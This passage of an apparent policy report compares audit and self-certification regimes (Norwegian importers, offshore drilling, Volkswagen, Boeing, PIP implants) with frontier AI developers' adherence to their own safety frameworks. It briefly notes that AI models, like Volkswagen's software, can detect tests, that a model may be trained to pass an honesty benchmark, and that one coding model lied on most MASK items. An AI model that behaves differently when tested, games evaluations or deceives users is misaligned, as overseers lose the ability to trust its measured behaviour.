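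These studies support outside checks, but the inspectors were government officials enforcing safety rules, and no company had hired them. The studies also compared inspection with no inspection, so they didn't measure, as the Norwegian experiment did, how much an inspector finds that a company's own declaration leaves out.

### Self-audits and visits in Norway

In 2007 Norway's environment agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It had about 2,000 importers to cover and little idea which ones broke the rules, so it assigned its checks at random. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2013) analyses the results, and an earlier version of the paper (Telle 2012) gives more detail.

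The agency carried out 534 audits, of which 114 were visits and 420 were self-audits. Both used the same form. In a self-audit, the company filled it in and posted it back, while on a visit an official filled it in at the company. Agency staff then read every form and decided whether the company had broken the rules.

At least one violation turned up in 54% of the visits but only 30% of the self-audits. A lottery had decided which companies got which audit, so the true share of violators should have been about the same in both groups. Self-audits therefore caught about five of every nine violators that visits would have caught.

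Telle calls this evasive reporting but accepts that some companies may not have known the rules. The agency also didn't record how serious the violations were, so most of the ones the self-audits missed might have been minor.

Self-audits did have some value. Among companies with no audit the year before, 41% had a violation. The rate was 12 percentage points lower after a self-audit and 28 points lower after a visit. Completing a form that an official would read may have taught companies the rules or prompted them to fix problems. But most of the later checks were also self-audits, so some companies may only have become better at filling in the form.

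The agency also sent randomly chosen companies a letter warning that audits would become much more frequent. The letter had no detectable effect. Violations turned up at 41% of the companies that got it and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that companies expected only a warning for a first violation, so they lost little by waiting until someone caught them. Texas gives AI companies a similar second chance by allowing them 60 days to cure a violation.

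### What carries over to AI developers

The Gujarat finding about who hires the auditor depends on incentives, so it should apply even in an industry with only five or six companies. It may apply more strongly there, because an auditor that lost one plant as a client in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others, while one that lost a frontier developer would lose a large part of its possible market. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest form of pressure, but the auditor would still want the developer to hire it again next year.

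Reputation could give auditors a reason to report honestly. Duflo and colleagues note that this incentive is stronger when a few firms dominate the market, but add that even in very concentrated American markets, reporting has not been reliably honest without oversight.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI auditing. An AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas a pollution auditor can measure an unfamiliar plant's smoke in a day. Few firms could audit AI developers at all. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors face high costs in getting to know a client. A public body could also assign the auditor without a lottery, which would still stop the developer from shopping for a lenient one. Preventing that was probably the main benefit of random assignment in Gujarat.

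Auditors' work may be easier to re-check for AI than for pollution in one respect. Smoke varies from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that an auditor tested, so a second team can repeat the test. Although there are few developers, each has many test results, access records and security settings, so a regulator could have someone else check a random fifth of an auditor's findings, much as the engineering colleges did.

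Re-checking works only for claims with a definite answer. Gujarat had a particulate limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second reading could show that the first was false. A claim to be "informed by" a standard is too vague to disprove this way.

The sizes of the effects depend much more on the setting. Norwegian importers may have overlooked rules that a frontier developer's lawyers know well, so the gap between 54% and 30% can't be used to estimate how much an AI company would leave out of its own report. A developer has less excuse for not knowing the rules, but admitting a failure may hurt it more.

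A similar trial could not measure the effect of audits on AI safety either. Suppose a lottery assigned audits to three of six developers. Even if all three then did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six.

Rare harms make the problem worse. If each unaudited developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and audits halved that chance, three unaudited developers would cause one about every 33 years on average and three audited ones about every 67. Researchers would need centuries of data to detect the difference, and the companies and their models would have changed greatly long before then. Regulators will have to judge AI audits by something they can observe sooner, such as how often a second examiner confirms the first one's findings.

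Penalties matter at any scale. After honest audits in Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest, which risked having their electricity cut off. An accurate report that an AI developer has broken its own safety commitments may change very little if the developer risks only a fine as small as the one in Illinois.

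## Case histories from offshore drilling, cars, aircraft and medical implants

Offshore oil drilling in the United States is probably the closest precedent for an AI law that relies on industry standards. A trade association wrote many of the safety standards, the government made many of them law, and companies decided for themselves how to manage the largest risks. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean. The disaster killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. Several official inquiries then examined the standards, the companies and the regulator together, which statistical studies rarely do.

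### Offshore drilling and the American Petroleum Institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has published nearly 700 standards and recommended practices since 1924. Nieves-Zárate points out in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* that regulators around the world use them more than any others in the oil and gas industry. The Interior Department had long turned API documents into federal rules through incorporation by reference.

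In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the national commission on the disaster accepted that API had technical expertise but found API's reliability on drilling safety "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist". Industry officials told the commission that API's proposed standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, rather than best practice. Because the government based its own rules on these standards, their weaknesses also undermined federal regulation.

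No meaningful federal rule covered some of the most important decisions at Macondo. These included how to cement the well, which seals it against oil and gas, and how to test the cement. They also included the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. The contractor Halliburton had prepared cement that repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting a good result. An inspector who checked only compliance with federal rules would have had no meaningful rule to apply to the cementing or to these tests.

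#### A voluntary standard for managing safety

In 1991 the offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service (MMS), proposed requiring companies to run a safety-management programme. The American Petroleum Institute (API) asked it to wait while the industry wrote a standard. MMS agreed and helped draft it. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), in 1993, and MMS then asked companies to follow it voluntarily.

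RP 75 is a management-system standard that covers subjects such as hazard analysis, training, equipment maintenance and audits. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, criticised the standard in detail in the *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). RP 75 used "should" where a stricter standard would use "shall", and it set no goal for reducing risk. It recommended reducing the likelihood or consequences of accidents "where unacceptable" but, like NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, left each company to decide what was unacceptable.

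Companies' commitment to the voluntary programme also faded. In 1998 operators responsible for 98% of offshore production reported having one, but by 2006 the figure was about 60%, according to BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), a rule from the agency that briefly succeeded MMS. In 2009 only 54% of operators had a programme, and some of those covered only part of RP 75. (The last figure counts companies instead of production, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.)

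MMS had meanwhile studied 310 incidents and linked most of them to four subjects in the standard, including hazard analysis and operating procedures. When it proposed in 2009 to make those four compulsory, most of the companies and groups that commented wanted the programme to stay voluntary, and most called the industry's safety record excellent. An operators' group that included BP compared the proposal to a hurricane because it said both were disruptive and expensive to recover from. The disaster happened before MMS finished the rule.

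Making RP 75 compulsory probably would not have prevented the blowout. The CSB found that BP and Transocean already had internal safety systems that would have satisfied the later rule. Both also had policies of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which is stricter than anything in the rule. They did not apply these policies effectively at Macondo, where BP's chart of the well's risks left out a blowout. Before the accident, BP could probably have said truthfully that it had a safety-management system in line with RP 75, but an outsider would have learned almost nothing about this well from that statement.

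#### Who should audit the operators

In October 2010 the government made all of RP 75 binding. API had last revised it in 2004. Operators had to audit their programmes, but their own qualified staff could still do the audits.

In 2012 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, considered how to tell whether the programmes worked. Its report, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, concluded that a "truly independent internal audit" could be more effective than a third-party one. The committee argued that a company's own people know the operation better and are more likely to act on what they find. One company's representative told the committee that if the regulator required outside audits, his firm would add them to its internal audits rather than accept them as a substitute.

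The committee attached strict conditions to internal audits. Nobody on the audit team should belong to the part of the company that ran the installation or had to meet its targets. The team should report to the highest practical level of management, and its members should be trained and accredited. Small operators that could not form such a team would need outside auditors. The regulator would also have to re-audit some facilities itself to check that the internal audits were honest.

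The committee based this advice mainly on its members' experience and on talks with companies and regulators, and it had no data comparing the two kinds of audit. In company accounting, by contrast, outside auditors found most of the weaknesses that firms had not yet fixed. The committee was also concerned mostly with improving safety rather than assuring the public. An internal team may find more faults than a visiting auditor and still give outsiders less reason to believe that it reported them.

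A separate internal authority can be demanding, though. The US Navy set up one for submarine safety after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a technical authority has accepted, and a third office enforces compliance. As of 2011, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under this system, according to *Changing Business as Usual*.

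*To ensure safety of offshore drilling and production, government should modify oversight* (2012) reported that the Academies' advice agreed with the regulator's planned changes except on one point about audits. In 2013 the regulator, by then the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), went ahead with outside audits and required an accredited firm to conduct every one. Companies had until June 2015 to comply. The audit team's leader must have no affiliation with the operator, but other members may be its employees, according to Mondaq's *BSEE Issues Revised Regulations for Safety and Environmental Management Systems SEMS II*.

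The operator still chooses and hires the audit firm, though BSEE presented this arrangement as the way to avoid conflicts of interest. An outside auditor removes the conflict of employees judging their own employer, but an auditor hired by the client also has a conflict, as the Gujarat trial showed.

API, which wrote the standard, also controls the body that accredits the auditors. The commission had wanted the industry to set up a safety body separate from API, but in 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. According to Nieves-Zárate, API approves the center's board members, charter and annual plans. In 2015 BSEE approved the center to accredit auditors, and by 2021 it was still the only body with that job.

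#### What the outside audits achieved

Audits became more useful as evidence. In the first round, mostly under the old rules, methods and report formats varied so much that BSEE could not tell how well many programmes worked. The accredited auditors used a common format, which let BSEE compare companies and identify recurring problems.

In the second round of audits, which covered 60 programmes, 47% of the auditors' findings were deficiencies. By the third round, every operator in the analysis had a programme, but half of the deficiencies concerned putting it into practice. More than 60% of all the deficiencies fell under the same five subjects as before, including hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. The analysis criticised auditors for working through a checklist and recommended paying more attention to the riskiest operations.

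BSEE published little about what it did with these findings. The penalties that Nieves-Zárate could trace were mostly for late or missing documents. In 2013, for example, BSEE cited 12 operators for failing to complete or submit audits, and ordered five to stop work. BSEE had not published an analysis of whether better audit results went with fewer accidents. The CSB had warned that the system could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" if BSEE did not independently judge the quality of the audits.

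The government still relies on industry documents. In June 2026 it incorporated another set, according to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026).

#### The British alternative

In Britain an offshore operator must submit a "safety case", in which it identifies the major hazards and argues that it has reduced each risk as far as reasonably practicable. The regulator must accept the safety case before work begins, and later inspects whether the company is following it. A frontier AI framework resembles a safety case in that the company writes its own plan and must then follow it. SB 53 does not require a regulator to accept the framework, or the company to keep reducing risk.

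From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission took this as evidence that safety depends on culture and regulation as well as the dangers of the work. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases, and most workplace deaths have little to do with blowouts. BP had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999 but still had serious accidents.

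### Cars that manufacturers certify themselves

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. This system dates from 1966, and people often cite it as proof that self-certification can work. However, the system relies on much more than the carmakers' own certification.

First, the government writes the standards, and the law requires it to state them in objective terms. In one brake test, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour must stop within 70 metres. When Chrysler challenged a crash-protection standard in 1972, a federal appeals court held that a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that the results must be based on instrument readings rather than opinions. The court found the specification for the crash-test dummy too loose to meet this requirement.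 Few of the standards that AI developers cite would come close to meeting the court's requirements.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also buys cars from ordinary dealers and has laboratories test them. A manufacturer can't prepare a special car for the test because it doesn't know which car the agency will buy. NHTSA tests only a small part of the market each year, but it could choose any model.

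If a car fails a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must report it to NHTSA within five working days of establishing the problem and repair the cars for free. These duties apply to defective cars even if they meet every standard, which gives some protection where the standards are inadequate. Fines for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million. Injured people can also sue, and under federal law, meeting a safety standard does not in itself exempt a company from liability.

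The system has still missed serious dangers. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some employees knew of problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA had received relevant information and failed to follow it up. The compliance tests did not cover this fault, so an outside laboratory repeating them would probably have passed the cars.

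It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety comes from self-certification. Europe requires approval before sale and has far fewer road deaths per person than the United States, but Americans drive more, in heavier vehicles and on different roads. Self-certification does not seem to have prevented cars from becoming much safer, at least where regulators and courts are ready to act on false claims.

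### Volkswagen and approval before sale

European countries use type approval, in which a national authority must approve a car model before the manufacturer can sell it. An outside technical service, paid by the manufacturer, carries out or witnesses the tests. At the time of the Volkswagen case, a manufacturer could choose which country to apply to, and one approval was valid throughout the European Union. A strict authority therefore risked losing business to a more lenient one.

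American emissions rules, unlike the safety rules, also require approval before sale. The EPA certifies each group of engines, relying largely on tests by the manufacturer. The Volkswagen scandal was therefore a failure of two approval systems and is not evidence against self-certification in particular.

Volkswagen installed software that detected the standard laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year until 2015, and about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. The limit was precise and the laboratories measured correctly, but the test was unreliable because the software could detect it, a problem that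 also arises with AI models.

Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Regulators in California and at the EPA then questioned the company for more than a year. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The requirement for prior approval gave regulators a powerful way to end the fraud, although the approval process had failed to detect it.

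European officials had less excuse for missing the cheating software. The European Parliament's inquiry reported in 2017 that the Commission's own scientists had measured large differences between laboratory and road emissions years earlier, and that national authorities had not looked for such software. Since 2020 the EU has kept approval before sale but added something like the American practice of buying cars and checking them. Member countries must test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

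### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the work to selected employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, the company paid these employees but they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, so the arrangement fell between self-certification and independent verification. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

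During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment sent to the FAA did not properly reflect the change. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not communicate well, so officials had trouble seeing what the system could do.

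According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the simulator result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

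The standards were also part of the problem. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules, and the House committee treated this as evidence that the rules were badly flawed. Even a fully independent examiner might have found that the aircraft complied, unless the examiner also questioned the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond.

A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was sound and had contributed to an excellent safety record. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's staff knew the design best. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and the power to fine Boeing supervisors who interfere with the people doing it.

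### Breast implants with an outside certificate

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had an outside certifier throughout its fraud. EU law required a notified body to assess the company before it could put the CE mark on its implants, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. From about 2001, PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Some 300,000 or more women worldwide received PIP implants. A British expert group found that they ruptured or leaked about twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term danger to health.

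TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2006, and announced every visit in advance. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it did not look at business records or have any implants tested during that period. PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork before the auditors arrived. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

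The certifier's job was mainly to assess PIP's design documents and quality-management system. These described a properly made implant, but PIP was making a different one. In 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it. Courts in France and Germany disagreed for years about whether it was liable.

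French inspectors exposed the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The inspectors could search the factory and stop sales, and unlike the certifier, they were following up a specific suspicion. EU rules now require an unannounced audit of implant manufacturers at least once every five years, in which auditors must test samples. That should make the same fraud harder, but a company could still cheat for several years between unannounced audits.

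### Conditions that separate success from failure

Whether the company or an outsider made the formal declaration explains rather little about these cases. Other conditions seem to matter more:

- The requirement has a definite answer. A stopping distance does, while RP 75's phrase "where unacceptable" does not.
- The requirement covers the main danger, or a regulator can act when it does not. American car recalls work this way. At Macondo there was no meaningful rule on cement to enforce.
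- The checker decides what to examine and when. NHTSA buys cars without warning, while PIP knew when its auditors were coming and Volkswagen's software knew when a test had begun.
- The people doing the checking can report bad news without losing their jobs or their client. Boeing's employees and the auditors of offshore operators are both in a difficult position here.
- Failures come to light through some other route as well. Surgeons noticed ruptured implants, researchers measured exhaust on the road, and structural failures in flight prompted a review of one light-sport aircraft.
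- A bad finding has serious consequences, such as a recall or a halt to sales.

American car safety comes closest to meeting all six conditions, and offshore drilling before 2010 met very few. The conditions can partly substitute for one another. The emissions tests Volkswagen had to pass were predictable, but outsiders could rent a car and measure its emissions themselves, so the deception eventually came out. When nobody outside a company can examine its product, the official check needs to be stronger.

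### The limits of learning from disasters

Investigators look for causes after a disaster and usually find some, but they seldom examine companies that had the same weaknesses and no accident. Suppose half of all operators are careless and have a 2% chance of a blowout each year, while the careful half have a 1% chance. In any year, 98% of the careless operators will have no blowout, and a third of the blowouts will happen to careful ones. Investigators of a careful operator's blowout could still find missed warnings and untidy records, and might blame habits that had made little difference.

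In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API's Erik Milito accused the Deepwater Horizon commission of using one accident to cast doubt on every company in the industry. The accusation is only partly fair, because the commission also listed 79 times that companies in the Gulf lost control of a well between 1996 and 2009. But that list doesn't show how often companies with good safety systems lost control compared with the rest.

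Hindsight also makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. BP's safety record in offshore drilling in the Gulf was reportedly excellent in the years before Macondo. In 2011 the commission called the FAA's reliance on engineers employed by companies such as Boeing "a good example" of government and industry sharing experts. Nine years later the House committee said failures in that arrangement had helped put a dangerous aircraft into service.

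## The record of AI developers under their own safety frameworks

No frontier AI developer has had a disaster like Macondo, so there are no accident inquiries. Some researchers have graded the companies' safety frameworks, and others have looked for public evidence that companies kept particular promises. A few watchdogs and reviewers have compared what a company did or knew with what its own rules required. These comparisons are the scarcest kind of evidence and the most useful for deciding whether a company's word can be trusted.

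### Grades for the published frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI later graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted risk management practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion asks whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

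The researchers scored every framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

The researchers graded what each document committed the company to do, so these percentages don't measure how safe a company is or how many of its promises it keeps. A company could earn points for setting a danger threshold that was far too high, and a careful company that published very little would score badly.

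SaferAI gave Amazon the highest security score, 74%, partly because Amazon's framework described its security over nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards. xAI got zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". This is a fair way to grade a document, since a reader can do much more with a named standard than with the word "appropriate", but SaferAI did not inspect Amazon's encryption.

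#### Is the field just young?

The researchers call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a new field. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, which includes board committees and internal audit. The imaginary company would score 75% there, against a median of 20%. It would score only 39% in analysing and evaluating risk, against a median of 17%. The low scores on risk analysis are understandable in a young field, where perhaps nobody yet knows how to put a measurable limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. But the field's youth is a poor excuse for the governance scores, because banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks got zero for internal audit.

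Some of the best practices may be less impressive than they look. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. A company with weaker models can more easily make strong promises, because it is less likely to have to act on them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Readers who suspect bias can check the reasoning the researchers published for all 780 scores.

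#### How the frameworks have changed

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities.

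Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In version 3.0 the company replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change might reflect something the company had learned, but without an explanation, an outsider can't tell whether it does or whether the company simply loosened the threshold.

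Anthropic published lengthy reasons for a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally if the company could not meet its safety requirements. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, posting a marked-up copy showing the changes each time. Readers can therefore see which promises the company has dropped, but they cannot hold it to them.

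The SaferAI scores therefore describe documents that the leading developers have mostly replaced. Some of the replacements are more specific. For instance, xAI's 2026 framework names a particular revision of a NIST security standard, so it would presumably no longer score zero for security.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent evidence, up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

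The institute found that several leading companies had published more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make pausing depend on what competitors do. A reader who judged the frameworks by their detail could easily miss that the most demanding promise in them had become weaker.

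The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the overall grades depend partly on its own views. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between a C+ and an F.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

Before any state required a framework, the main test of whether developers kept their promises was their record on eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

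Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each item, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

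A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and for most of the commitments the companies never promised to publish any. A company might have had excellent security but not disclosed it, to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore can't distinguish broken promises from promises kept in private. But the need for secrecy can't excuse all of the zeros, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three items on model weights.

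Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Half of the companies made no systems that generate sound or images and passed automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%, more than companies achieved on any other commitment. Many of the eight followed Content Credentials, a technical standard from an industry coalition. Having a definite standard probably helped, because companies knew what to adopt and outsiders could look for the mark in a file. However, six of the eight sat on the coalition's steering committee, so they might have adopted the standard even without promising the White House anything.

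Vague wording made some of the other promises easy to keep. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked at their promise to reward people who found flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had set up reward programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

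The same developer can look very different depending on which yardstick the graders use:

| Developer | White House promises, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score, before February 2026 (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*) | Framework grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
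| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D |

OpenAI scored 83% when assessed on whether it had published some adequate sign of doing what it promised, but 33% against a benchmark drawn from nuclear power and aviation. The companies' ranking is fairly stable, and OpenAI and Anthropic are at the top each time. An outsider can therefore learn something about which developers commit to more, but very little about whether any developer's commitments are sufficient.

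### When a developer interprets its own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's case and summarises OpenAI's reply.

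The missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to the Midas Project, the "High" classification should have triggered them. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report for the model that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

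OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy (working alone for long periods). It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI may have been sincere about what it intended the framework to mean. But under its interpretation, the safeguards depend on whether a model can act autonomously, which the company cannot measure reliably, so a model could have that ability without triggering them. A more cautious company would have assumed that the model was autonomous until it could show otherwise. The framework let OpenAI decide whether to make that assumption, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

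#### Could California act?

SB 53 had been in force for only about a month. To win a case over the missing safeguards, the Attorney General would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document that legally bound OpenAI in February 2026. The framework that OpenAI now identifies as its SB 53 document dates from May. He would also have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread the Preparedness Framework. A sincere misreading might not be a defense, since the good-faith exception seems to cover only false statements.

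A case about false statements would be harder to win. The phrase "activating associated safeguards" could mislead someone who read only the introduction, but OpenAI qualified it later in the same report and could argue that it acted in good faith.

Gallagher describes no action by California and complains that nobody is making the companies follow their rules. She was writing in the spring of 2026 or later, only months after the law took effect, and prosecutors often investigate without announcing it, so her account doesn't show that the state did nothing, then or afterwards. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for a company that Gallagher says is worth $730 billion. A court's interpretation of the framework might matter more, because every developer would learn from it how much room it has to interpret its own rules.

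#### Rules with numbers

xAI's framework had a much more definite rule. In August 2025 the company wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

The numerical limit was of some use, because nobody could dispute that 71.9% is more than 50%. The argument was instead about which models the rule covered, and there xAI again interpreted the rule for itself. Its excuse is not very persuasive, since a coding model that can act on a computer may do more damage by lying than a chatbot can. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that scored 49%. xAI may have made this model more honest in order to meet the limit, or it may have trained the model to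 do well on the test.

The Midas Project's complaint against Google is more speculative. Google had committed to new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said Deep Think ran on, had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had also run additional ones.

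A week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documents. Gallagher infers from the timing and test scores that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, users had a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed them to an evaluation of the old one. Even so, Google may have done all the evaluations it promised without publishing them.

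Gallagher advocates stricter rules in her article, and she chose cases that support her position. The four companies she criticises, which include Anthropic, must have made many release decisions that nobody disputed, so the cases don't show how often developers break their rules. They do show that when a rule is unclear and a release is pending, the developer decides what the rule means.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

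A dispute about Anthropic's rules produced unusually good evidence, because an outside reviewer had read the company's private reasoning. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to prepare safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

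Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace.

The private version of Anthropic's report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which reviewed the report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

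METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement accurately gave its best guess, but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and that the company thought the models might have crossed it. Someone with only the published report could not have discovered this.

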